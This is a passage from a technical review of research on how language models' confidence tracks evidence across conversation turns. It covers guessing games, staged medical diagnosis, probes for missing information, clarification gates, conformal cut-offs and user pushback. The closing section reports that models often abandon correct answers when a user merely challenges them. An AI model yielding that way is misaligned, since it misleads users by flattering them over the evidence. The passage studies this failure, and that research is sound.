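4. The researchers discard any dialogue that never reaches this point.

This produced 1,848 turns about 226 objects and 1,625 turns about 223 cities. They then tested four open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Each model read the stored clues up to a given turn and made a guess, which they scored with each signal.

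Every model receives the same stored histories, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out two features of real conversation. The models never choose what to ask, and their own earlier guesses are missing from the history, so a wrong guess at turn 2 cannot mislead a model at turn 5.

Under the stopping rule, every dialogue ends with sufficient clues, so the test never includes a user who stops too soon. The rule also makes correct guesses and sufficient clues arrive at about the same time, which helps P(Sufficient) because the study grades it by accuracy. GUESS has 7.3 turns per city on average, so a model that was right only on the last turn of each dialogue would have an accuracy of about 14%. The four models scored between 12.9% and 18.6%. Sufficiency and accuracy would differ more in conversations where lucky early guesses are common.

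### InfoECE and Kendall's tau

Ordinary ECE groups answers by their confidence. InfoECE groups them by how much of the dialogue the model has seen, which is i/L for turn i of a dialogue with L turns. With B groups,

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where accuracy(b) and confidence(b) are averages over all turns in group b. Lower is better.

Kendall's tau measures whether confidence rises. It compares every pair of turns in a dialogue and counts the pairs in which the later turn has higher confidence and those in which it has lower confidence:

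τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / (L(L − 1)/2)

It is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and −1 if it always falls. The study averages it over dialogues.

Here is an invented dialogue of four turns.

| Turn | Fraction seen | Confidence | Correct? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | no | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | no | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.9 | yes | 0.1 |

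If each turn is its own group, InfoECE is the average gap, 0.25. Of the six pairs of turns, five rise and one falls (turn 2 to turn 3), so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The study reports both measures as percentages, so these would be 25 and 67.

InfoECE can hide errors that cancel out within a group. Suppose a group contains two dialogues at their last turn, one with a wrong guess at confidence 1 and the other with a right guess at confidence 0. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap for that group is 0. Ordinary ECE would be 1, the worst possible value.

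Kendall's tau (τ) does not depend on whether the guess is right. In the city game, self-consistency rose at every turn while the model settled on Chiang Mai, which gives a perfect τ of 1, although the answer was wrong and confidence in it should have fallen. τ also does not depend on the size of each step. If the clues become sufficient only at the last of eight turns, a perfect sufficiency signal would be 0 for seven turns and then 1. The signal rises in only 7 of the 28 pairs of turns, so τ is 0.25. A useless signal that rises slightly at every turn, from 0.90 to 0.97, would score 1.

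Developers of a live system also need to know whether high-confidence guesses are right more often than low-confidence ones at the same stage of a conversation. Neither measure tests this, and the study does not report AUROC.

### Results by method

The table gives InfoECE for the two larger models on three of the datasets. The last row, a baseline that the study does not include, uses a confidence of 0 at every turn. Its InfoECE is roughly the model's average accuracy.

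| Signal | Llama 70B, 20Q | Llama 70B, GUESS | Llama 70B, GRACE | Qwen 72B, 20Q | Qwen 72B, GUESS | Qwen 72B, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 59.63 | 65.52 | 39.06 | 47.92 | 67.04 | 43.18 |
| P(True) | 67.82 | 79.97 | 37.04 | 42.12 | 57.56 | 31.86 |
| Self-consistency | 32.99 | 56.88 | 15.91 | 45.69 | 68.93 | 32.38 |
| P(Sufficient) | 13.05 | 5.27 | 11.52 | 45.86 | 28.32 | 32.93 |
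| Always 0 | 33.87 | 18.58 | 48.27 | 32.36 | 16.12 | 47.49 |

Stated percentages and P(True) were far too high, so their InfoECE was mostly between 40 and 80. On GUESS, the models' average stated confidence was typically 70 to 90%, but fewer than one in five guesses was right.

P(Sufficient) had the lowest InfoECE in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, self-consistency in five and P(True) in two. On the quiz questions, where one answer is fixed from the start, self-consistency had the lowest InfoECE in four of the eight combinations and P(Sufficient) in three, although Zhang and colleagues describe self-consistency as usually the best calibrated on these questions.

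On GUESS, P(Sufficient) works very well for Llama 70B, but none of the other 19 combinations of model and method clearly beats a baseline that always reports a confidence of 0. On 20Q with Qwen 72B, every method does worse than that baseline.

Some published values are doubtful. When Llama 70B had to reason before stating a percentage, its InfoECE on GRACE was 96.04 and its average accuracy was 48.27%. To produce both values together, the model would have to be fully confident and almost always wrong in about half of the groups, and have no confidence and be almost always right in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with a τ of 61.30 for the same signal. The two Llama models' values of 80.97 and 87.70 on TRICKME look wrong for the same reason.

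P(Sufficient) had the highest Kendall's τ in eight combinations, and a stated percentage, with or without reasoning, had the highest in the other eight. For Qwen 72B on GUESS, P(Sufficient) reached a τ of 83.76. The same model's stated percentages also rose fairly steadily, with a τ of 52.81 to 72.59 without reasoning, but they started much too high. A rising stated percentage can therefore indicate that a conversation is making progress even when the percentage itself is misleading.

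Self-consistency had a τ of only 2.59 for Llama 70B on GUESS. Samples can agree on a default answer long before the clues justify it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* gives a similar example, in which a patient mentions only general symptoms such as fever and the model repeatedly diagnoses flu because flu is common.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the correct answer at every turn instead of the model's current guess. For Llama 70B on GUESS, the τ for self-consistency then rose from 2.59 to 62.77, and the τ for P(Sufficient) rose from 81.51 to 86.55. The share of samples that name the right city grows with the clues, but a score for the current guess doesn't measure this when the guess is wrong. The paper describes the improvement as general, yet the τ for Llama 70B's stated percentage on GUESS fell from 16.92 to −11.16. A deployed system cannot use this version because it requires the correct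 answer.

### The placebo test

Confidence might rise simply because the conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a clue with an exchange that adds no information, such as asking whether the city has roads and answering yes. They measured how much confidence changed from the previous turn after the real clue and after the empty exchange. The table shows these changes on GUESS in percentage points.

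| Model | P(Sufficient), empty | P(Sufficient), clue | P(True), empty | P(True), clue | Self-consistency, empty | Self-consistency, clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +1.70 | +9.84 | +11.75 | +9.69 | −3.09 | +12.56 |
| Llama 70B | −11.30 | +13.31 | −0.02 | +7.01 | +0.76 | +19.91 |
| Qwen 7B | −21.34 | +4.39 | −3.78 | +10.32 | −4.75 | −4.62 |
| Qwen 72B | −11.80 | −12.98 | +14.61 | +29.27 | −0.14 | +11.48 |

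For Llama 70B, P(Sufficient) fell from 14.27 to 2.97 after an empty exchange and rose to 27.58 after a real clue. P(True) was more sensitive to length. For Qwen 72B, P(True) rose by 14.61 points after an empty exchange, half as much as after a real clue. For Llama 8B, it rose more after the empty exchange than after the clue.

Zhang and colleagues treat the fall in P(Sufficient) after an empty exchange as a strength. But the earlier clues are still in the history, so P(Sufficient) should not change. A system that tracks it could wrongly register small talk as a loss of information.

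The difference between the two changes is more informative, because it compares the effect of a clue with that of an equally long exchange without one. Averaged over the four models, this difference is 14.3 points for P(Sufficient), 11.6 for self-consistency and 8.4 for P(True). But for Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) fell slightly more after the real clue than after the empty exchange. On 20Q, the difference was 1.9 points for Qwen 72B and between 17 and 29 points for the other three models.

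Across both datasets and all five methods, real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons, and empty exchanges did so in 18. In the published version's abstract, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe P(Sufficient) as "robustly tracking evidence accumulation". The results support this description for the two Llama models and Qwen 7B, but not for Qwen 72B.

### The same clues in one message

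Zhang and colleagues also had a model condense the clues into a sentence or two and asked for a guess from this summary alone. Accuracy changed by less than one point on average. Laban and colleagues, by contrast, found large losses in sharded conversations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own tasks avoid complicated arithmetic. Another likely reason is that the models' own earlier guesses were absent.

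Confidence changed much more than accuracy. On 20Q, the average P(Sufficient) fell from 63.13 to 13.23 for Qwen 7B and from 34.80 to 15.30 for Llama 70B. Qwen 7B's lower average is closer to its accuracy of about 25%. Llama 70B's average went from 1 point above its accuracy to 17 points below it.

According to the paper's appendix, summaries make P(Sufficient) less well calibrated for small models and better calibrated for large ones. However, the labels of the two Llama models appear to be swapped. The appendix lists an InfoECE of 9.81 for Llama 70B with summaries on 20Q, but InfoECE cannot be far below the difference between average accuracy and average confidence, which is 17 points. The appendix also lists 40.29 for Llama 70B without summaries, which is close to the main result for Llama 8B (41.08) and far from the one for Llama 70B (13.05).

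With the labels corrected, summaries lowered InfoECE for Llama 8B from 40.29 to 9.81 and raised it for Llama 70B from 6.99 to 24.57. For Qwen 72B on GUESS, they lowered it from 27.51 to 2.55. The effect showed no consistent pattern with model size. When a service compresses long conversations, P(Sufficient) is likely to shift, and a cut-off chosen on full transcripts may no longer be suitable.

### Sufficiency probes on newer models

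Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested a measure closely related to P(Sufficient) on Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models released in 2026. Before the model answered, they asked it whether the available information was sufficient and measured the probability of "answer now" as opposed to "seek more information". They presented each set of evidence in a single message, so the test covers changes in information but not the effects of conversation.

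They presented the same question with different pieces of evidence and sampled ten answers each time to measure the model's success rate. One question was who the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. Answering it requires three paragraphs, one identifying the religion as Islam, one naming Ali as the convert, and one naming the arbitrator. Whenever the model saw any paragraphs, it saw three, with unhelpful paragraphs on related subjects replacing any that were missing, so it could not judge by length. On questions of this type, when the model had only the first two relevant paragraphs, the probe's average confidence was 0.71, but the model's success rate was 0.06.

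The probe's confidence therefore depended on the amount of relevant material and depended little on whether the decisive paragraph was there. When the model had two of the three paragraphs, confidence was similar whichever two they were, but success was high only if they included the last one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes a related effect in its summary of earlier work: confirming one intermediate fact can make confident wrong answers more frequent until the evidence is complete.

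Li and colleagues also use a measure that avoids the main weakness of Kendall's tau. They correlate the change in confidence with the change in success rate between pairs of evidence sets on the same question, so a signal that rises by the same amount with every clue does not score well. The untrained probe's correlations were between 0.25 and 0.45 across four models and three datasets. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.69 and 0.79, so it was moderately useful for ranking.

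With the same prompt, the probe was overconfident on all three datasets for Qwen3.5-9B but underconfident on all three for Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6, so a single correction would make its estimates worse for some of these models. Training on measured success rates, which requires reference answers, lowered the misplaced confidence from 0.71 to 0.16. It also raised the correlation for every model and dataset, to as much as 0.72.

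### Medical cases revealed piece by piece

Medical diagnosis is a more realistic version of the guessing game. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 from 1% to 100% of each patient's information in six steps. For each method, it correlated average confidence with average accuracy across the six steps.

| Signal | Model | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | GPT-4.1 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
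| Stated percentage | Llama 3.1 | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.972 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 | 0.722 | 0.510 | 0.897 |
| P(True) | Llama 3.1 | 0.364 | 0.232 | 0.585 |

The two studies measure different things, so these results for stated percentages are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, though they look much better. A correlation does not depend on the level of confidence, so percentages that rise from 80 to 95 while accuracy rises from 10 to 60 could have a correlation close to 1. Six points is also a small sample, and none of the P(True) correlations was statistically significant. A signal with a high correlation may also fail to pick out the wrong diagnoses. On MedQA, stated percentages followed average accuracy closely but separated right from wrong diagnoses poorly, and methods based on agreement between samples did best.

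A small model may also state high confidence before it has much evidence. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), models gather evidence about images step by step. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence exceeded 0.7 after the first step in 46% of runs, compared with 13% for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The small model's average confidence when it stopped was higher for wrong answers (0.93) than for right ones (0.89). The prompt set a threshold of 90%, and the small model's stated confidence seemed to follow this threshold more than the evidence.

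In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) marked the turn at which the evidence becomes sufficient. They split 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings each and revealed one finding per turn. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and its first choice ended the case. Three other models had to agree on the exact turn at which only one diagnosis remained possible, which was the 21st on average. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurate.

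To measure confidence without affecting the conversation, they copied it at each turn and used the copy to compute the model's probability for each diagnosis. The table shows how results changed when the models reasoned before responding. All figures are percentages, and accuracy covers only cases in which the model chose a diagnosis.

| Model | Early answers, without reasoning | With | Accuracy, without | With | ECE, without | With |
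|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 99.7 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 99.6 | 55.4 | 17.3 | 66.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 36.8 | 31.3 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 97.3 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 39.7 |

Reasoning made calibration worse in all seven models that they tested with and without it. Part of this may come from how they measured calibration. With reasoning on, the model gives its probabilities after writing out an argument in which it may already have chosen a diagnosis, so a high probability can be just a repetition of that choice. The rise in early answers does not depend on these probabilities, and it shows that longer reasoning did not make the models wait for sufficient evidence.

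The timing of the user's question also matters. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that moving the diagnostic question to a later turn reduced premature answers and improved the accuracy of the first diagnosis by up to 62.6%.

Feng and colleagues also ran a test similar to the placebo experiment, adding either a repeated finding or clinically irrelevant text. Neither contains new diagnostic information, yet the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5 to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Reordering the findings that came before the point of sufficiency changed the final outcome in 29.0 to 52.9% of comparisons. When the model was still waiting at that point in both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities, but the outcomes still often differed.

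## Experiments on detecting that the user has not said enough

A model that doesn't have enough evidence to answer can ask the user for more. To ask at the right time, a system has to distinguish missing information in the user's request from missing knowledge in the model, even though both can make sampled answers disagree.

### When to ask and when to warn

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) introduces 539 sets of three related questions to separate the causes of disagreement. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one omits information the model needs. The table shows an illustrative set, in which the question beginning "Name one" comes from the dataset and the other two are invented.

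| Question | Why answers may differ | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Which faction fought for Charles I in the English Civil War? | the model doesn't know | look it up or decline |
| Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | both answers are right | give either |
| Which faction did he fight for in the Civil War? | the user hasn't said who "he" is | ask |

A warning that the answer may be wrong is reasonable if the model may lack the information needed, such as which faction supported the king. It does little for a user who wrote an ambiguous "he", because one more message from the user would make clear who was meant. The three open models tested seldom responded with a clarifying question. They usually gave a confidently worded answer based on one interpretation.

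No method was best throughout, and the best signal depended on the cause of the uncertainty. Where several answers were valid, token-probability signals could beat agreement between samples, because correct samples also disagree with each other. Goloburda and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete questions and counted a request for clarification as the correct response to an incomplete one. On this mix, stated confidence ranked first for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and second for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

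### What the spread of answers leaves open

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that agreement signals track missing knowledge only for unambiguous questions. It defines missing knowledge as the divergence between the true distribution over answers and the model's distribution p. If only one answer is correct, this divergence equals −log p(correct answer). High entropy then means that no answer, including the correct one, has a high probability.

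This link does not hold when there are several valid answers, and the non-identifiability argument then applies to any score computed from p alone. The true distribution might be exactly p, which makes the divergence 0, or the only correct answer might be the one the model considers least likely, which makes the divergence at least log K for K possible answers. If a model gives two answers equal probability, its missing knowledge could therefore be 0 or 0.69 nats.

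Tomov and colleagues restrict their analysis to questions that no clarification can settle, but incomplete questions also make it hard to tell missing information from gaps in the model's knowledge. A model may split evenly between Borden and Meighen because the user left out the month, or because the user gave the month but the model hasn't learned who held office then. The answers look alike, but the history includes the month only in the second case. A signal that also uses the history, as P(Sufficient) does, could distinguish the two cases, and the proof does not rule this out.

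Output signals carry little information about ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* tested how well signals from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, six uncertainty measures had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, reached 0.71 and 0.73. The classifiers had no such advantage on TriviaQA, where they scored 0.54 and 0.56 and the six uncertainty measures scored 0.56 to 0.57.

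### Clarifying the question and answering again

A system can also test for missing information by adding possible clarifications to the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question and collects answers to each. It then splits the total entropy into the mutual information between clarification and answer, which measures ambiguity, and the average entropy that remains after clarification, which mostly measures the model's lack of knowledge.

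Suppose the clarifications of the Canadian question are "in January" and "in December", with equal weight.

| Model | Total entropy | Due to ambiguity | Left after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows who held office in each month | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Guesses between the two men every time | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first model should ask for the month, and the second should look up the answer. The split can be no better than the clarifications, and a model with no information about Meighen may not ask about the month.

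Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, make this dependence on the model part of their definition of ambiguity. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model may know only one of them. Their method, CircleClar, estimates which valid answers a model knows, using only its text:

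1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers, and pool the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that this answer becomes the only correct one.
3. Have the model answer the rewritten question several times.
4. Keep the original answer if it is the most frequent result and its share reaches a set threshold.

If several answers remain, the system has a reason to ask the user for more information. If one remains, it can answer, and if none remain, it can decline. CircleClar recovered the set of known answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, which covered general questions and database queries.

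The method needs no reference answers, but a wrong answer can pass the test because the model may give the same wrong name every time. A model that has information about only the 2016 film will also name Johansson without asking which film the user means, even if the user means the 1967 one. Tang and colleagues accept this because such a model has no alternative to offer. They tested separate questions, so the experiment does not show how the surviving set changes as a user adds information.

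### Reading missing information from hidden states

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used linear probes to track missing information through whole conversations. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a score from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Their probes use the hidden state at the last token before the model replies, and a high score means that information is missing. These probes are different from the follow-up questions used for P(True) and P(Sufficient).

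Their benchmark has 423 conversations, of which 92 are maths problems, 164 ask for small Python functions and 167 ask the model to turn a data record into a sentence. As in sharded conversations, the user reveals one detail per turn, in random order. Each task has a list of required details, and a turn is labelled underspecified until the user has revealed all of them. This gives 1,661 labelled turns. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user reveals the last required detail before the final turn, so a turn's position alone does not determine its label.

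The researchers began with 504 generated conversations. Eight researchers checked the labels and found that the lists repeatedly included details that only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway. They used a language model from a different family than the generator to shorten these lists, and dropped 81 conversations that they could not repair or that had other faults.

The first probes, trained on single questions, worked well across datasets where the same kind of information was missing. When they were trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 over six models. For two sets of questions about a passage, it was 0.77 to 0.90.

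The same probes failed in dialogue. Probes on the middle and late layers, which had worked best on single questions, had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. At 0.20, a probe usually ranks the turns in the wrong order. Probes on the first one or two layers did better, at 0.77 to 0.85, but part of that signal came from surface features of the text. When used as a stopping rule, the probes switched to "sufficient" too early in 74 to 98% of conversations, by 1.3 to 2.3 turns on average. The models' own replies may contribute to the failure, because removing them from the history raised the best AUROC for one model from 0.789 to 0.829.

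Probes trained on dialogues did much better, but so did far simpler methods. One is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in the user's messages and ignores their order. Another uses only a turn's position relative to the length of the conversation, which is unavailable until the conversation ends. The last column shows the average result when turns are compared only with others of the same number, for turns 2 to 4.

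| Method | AUROC, all turns | AUROC, same turn number |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on dialogues | 0.925–0.935 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Bag of words | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Relative position | 0.934 | 0.81 |

Much of the 0.93 therefore comes from late turns being sufficient more often than early ones. Even among turns with the same number, the probe has almost no advantage over word counts. The hidden states contain information about sufficiency, but the experiment gives no evidence that they contain more than the user's words do.

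The probes also need training turns that someone has labelled as sufficient or insufficient, and the researchers used further labelled turns to convert raw scores into probabilities. The labelling did not require reference answers, because a person can see that a price is missing without solving the problem. P(Sufficient) needs no such labels, but Kamiński and colleagues did not compare their probes with it.

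### A gate that asks a question

The researchers then required the model to ask one question about the most important missing detail whenever the dialogue-trained probe gave a probability of at least 0.5 that information was missing. They used each probe only on conversations that were not in its training data.

The simulated user could answer questions. A language model chose which unrevealed detail fitted the question, and the user sent it word for word. If none fitted, the user replied that there were no further details. A human judge approved 56 of 60 sampled exchanges and found none that revealed too much.

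In one conversation, a user bakes muffins, donates a quarter of them and wants to know how much the rest will raise. The model was Qwen3.5-9B.

| Turn | New detail | Enough to answer? | Probability of missing information | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 trays | no | 0.995 | asks how many muffins each tray holds |
| 2 | 12 muffins per tray | no | 0.793 | asks for the price |
| 3 | $2 each | no | 0.345 | answers $144 |
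| 4 | a quarter go to charity | yes | 0.403 | answers $108 |

The gate did not detect that information was missing at turn 3. Any cut-off low enough to flag turn 3 would also have flagged turn 4, where the probability was higher even though nothing was missing. The error did no harm, because the model corrected its answer once the donation was mentioned.

The probe gate's precision, the share of its questions that came at underspecified turns, was 0.74 to 0.88, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for a gate that fired equally often but at random. The probe gate fired at 68 to 90% of the underspecified turns. The next table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

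| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1-8B | Gemma 4-12B | Ministral 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap of all user messages before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate given the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
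| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| Gate that asks until no detail is left | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.915 |

The probe gate was significantly better than ordinary generation for Granite and Gemma, significantly worse for Qwen and about equal for Ministral. It never beat the recap, which needs no probe and no extra question. For Granite, a simple instruction to ask when unsure did far better than the gate.

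Better detection would not help much, because a gate given the true labels gained at most 0.08, and for Qwen it did worse than ordinary generation. One reason is that premature answers did little harm here. Conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, differing by at most 0.04 in every model. This conflicts with the evidence that a model's earlier replies can mislead it, perhaps because these conversations had only three to five scripted turns.

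The models also asked poor questions. In 62 to 77% of the gated conversations, they asked at least one that the remaining details could not answer. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how models use a clarification, and they advise against relying on their gate as a safeguard. In all four models, the gate that kept asking until the script ran out did better than the gate with the true labels, which suggests that stopping as soon as the information is sufficient may not be the best policy. A deployed system could not copy that gate exactly, because the gate has to know how many details the user is still holding back.

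### Turning a score into a guarantee

The cut-off of 0.5 in the muffin conversation does not guarantee any limit on how often the model will answer too soon. Conformal prediction uses a calibration set of labelled examples to choose a cut-off with such a guarantee. For example, a developer has 99 questions with known answers and gives each correct answer a score, which is higher if the model rates the answer as less plausible. The developer uses the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. If a new question comes from the same source, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. A list of all answers that score at or below the cut-off therefore contains the correct one at least 90% of the time.

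The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score makes the list too long to be useful. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration examples and the new case carries no information. The 90% is an average over calibration sets and new cases, so it is not guaranteed for each user or type of question.

Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, extend this idea to a chatbot that must decide when to stop asking. After each user reply, GPT-4o rewrites the conversation as one question and scores its clarity from 0 to 1. The chatbot asks for more until the clarity score exceeds a cut-off λ. To choose λ, the method takes the lowest value for which

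(1/n) × Σ Aᵢ(λ) ≥ ((n + 1)/n) × γ

where n is the number of calibration conversations, γ is the chosen success rate, and Aᵢ(λ) is 1 if conversation i was already unambiguous when the chatbot would have answered. The factor (n + 1)/n makes the requirement slightly stricter, so that the average still reaches γ if the next conversation fails.

The experiment used ClariQ, a collection of questions and clarifications written by people. Removing conversations with uninformative replies such as "I don't know" left 316 of the original 498, and half of these were used for calibration. With n = 158 calibration conversations and a target success rate of γ = 0.9, the chatbot must ask enough questions in at least 144 of them. On the other half, the success rate was close to the target. Higher targets required more questions, but the chatbot did not just ask as many as possible.

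The way the researchers prepared the data limits what the guarantee means. Every ClariQ conversation has three clarifications. To vary the number of questions needed, they removed intermediate versions from some conversations, and they labelled only the last version as clear. If a question was already clear after one reply, the label is wrong, and the guarantee applies to the label rather than to whether the question was actually clear. The guarantee also doesn't cover the users they filtered out, who often answer "No" or "I'm not sure" and are probably the hardest to help. Finally, it concerns whether the chatbot has asked enough, not whether its answer is correct.

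### Choosing the most useful question

A system that has decided to ask still needs to choose a question. The standard criterion is expected information gain, the average amount by which the user's reply will reduce entropy. If the user could have any of 20 animals in mind, all equally likely, a question that splits them ten and ten gains 0.69 nats. Asking whether the animal is a zebra gains only 0.20 nats on average, because the reply will probably be no and leave 19 candidates.

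This calculation needs good probabilities. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, found that entropy computed from a Llama model's probabilities stayed nearly flat throughout a guessing game, even as the model learned more. They replaced it with the size of a conformal list of answers, which sets an upper limit on the true entropy. Their method works as follows:

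1. For each conversation length, use labelled examples to find the cut-off at which the list contains the correct answer at the chosen rate.
2. At each turn, estimate for every available question how long the list would be after the user's reply.
3. Ask the question that leaves the shortest list on average.
4. Stop when the estimates for every question vary by less than a set amount.

The test game had 20 animals and up to 20 questions.

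| Method | Replies | Questions asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | yes or no | 11.40 | 0.31 |
| Conformal list | yes or no | 11.87 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans several questions ahead | yes or no | 13.57 | 0.57 |
| Entropy | free text | 10.04 | 0.65 |
| Conformal list | free text | 10.58 | 0.83 |

Chan and colleagues emphasise the gain in accuracy from 0.57 to 0.83, but the two methods being compared received different kinds of reply. When both received free-text replies, accuracy was 0.65 with entropy and 0.83 with the conformal list, though the entropy result had a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs. When both received yes-or-no replies, the difference of 0.06 was within the noise.

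On medical exam questions, the method chose better questions than entropy did in internal medicine and paediatrics but not in neurology. The neurology calibration set had only 36 cases, and the lists contained the correct answer less often than intended.

Unlike Conf-Gen, this method needs reference answers for its calibration examples. Its guaranteed rate is also an average over the kind of histories sampled for calibration, such as those with randomly chosen questions. In use, the method chooses its questions deliberately and produces different histories, so the guarantee does not strictly hold. Chan and colleagues use the list mainly to compare questions, which does not require a strict guarantee.

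### Planning several questions ahead

The best next question may depend on what the system can ask afterwards. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, combine information gain with a search over future turns. Their system, CUP, has at most five turns to recommend the user's target film or product from 300 candidates.

CUP first gives each candidate a probability based on how similar its description is to the conversation so far. A language model then proposes questions with fixed options, and CUP simulates the possible replies by looking up the candidates' attributes. The search favours questions with a high expected information gain, rewards successful recommendations, and penalises long conversations and wrong recommendations. After each real reply, CUP removes candidates that contradict it and updates the remaining probabilities. CUP makes a recommendation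 if entropy is below half its maximum and one candidate has a probability of at least 0.8. It also makes one if the search favours recommending, two or fewer candidates remain, or the turns run out.

Neither the entropy nor the search uses reference answers, although the researchers chose the cut-offs using a validation set. The entropy measures uncertainty about which item the user wants, and the system calculates it from text similarity and the user's replies, without using the language model's token probabilities.

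The researchers removed parts of CUP to see what each contributes. The table gives success rates in percent with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Version | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted directly | 37.1 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| Candidate list, random actions | 53.4 | 50.6 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
| Candidate list, highest immediate information gain | 65.2 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
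| Candidate list, search without information gain | 72.7 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 81.6 |
| Full system | 82.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |

Information gain adds 8 to 9 points to a system that already searches ahead, so the uncertainty signal is useful in itself. Searching ahead adds 13 to 18 points to a system that looks only at the next question. The candidate list also matters, since even random actions beat direct prompting by 13 to 19 points. Software applies each reply by deleting candidates from the list, which may be why asking helps more clearly here than in the experiment by Kamiński and colleagues, where the language model had to use the new details itself.

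For comparison, the researchers adapted an older method that samples ten guesses about the user's intention at each turn and makes a recommendation once their entropy is low. It succeeded in only 48 to 51% of conversations. In three of the four domains, it did about as well as CUP with random actions.

The test conditions are easier than real use because the target is always among the 300 candidates and the simulated user is told which offered option is correct. Real users change their minds, misread questions or want something that is not in stock. Ling and colleagues suggest that a language model could generate the candidates for open-ended requests, but they have not tested this.

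This system can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low. In one reported failure, the target rose from 73rd of 300 candidates to 11th of 53, then 6th of 11, then 3rd of 6, and CUP then recommended the wrong item. Each question had removed many candidates, but none had separated the target from its closest rivals.

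## Experiments in which the user pushes back

A user may also dispute an answer without giving a reason. Each clue in the city game adds information, so confidence should rise, but "Are you sure?" adds no evidence about the question. Models often change their answers anyway. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) summarises the FlipFlop experiment, in which models changed 46% of their answers on average after a challenge and accuracy fell by about 17%.

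Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured how user pushback affects a model's confidence. Three open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and NQ (search queries). Each model then received one of eight critical messages, chosen at random. One message calls the model's response stupid, another says that most people would disagree, and only one of the eight proposes a different answer. The exchange continued until the model changed its answer or reached five turns, and GPT-3.5 marked every reply against a reference answer.

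### Calibration error at a fixed turn

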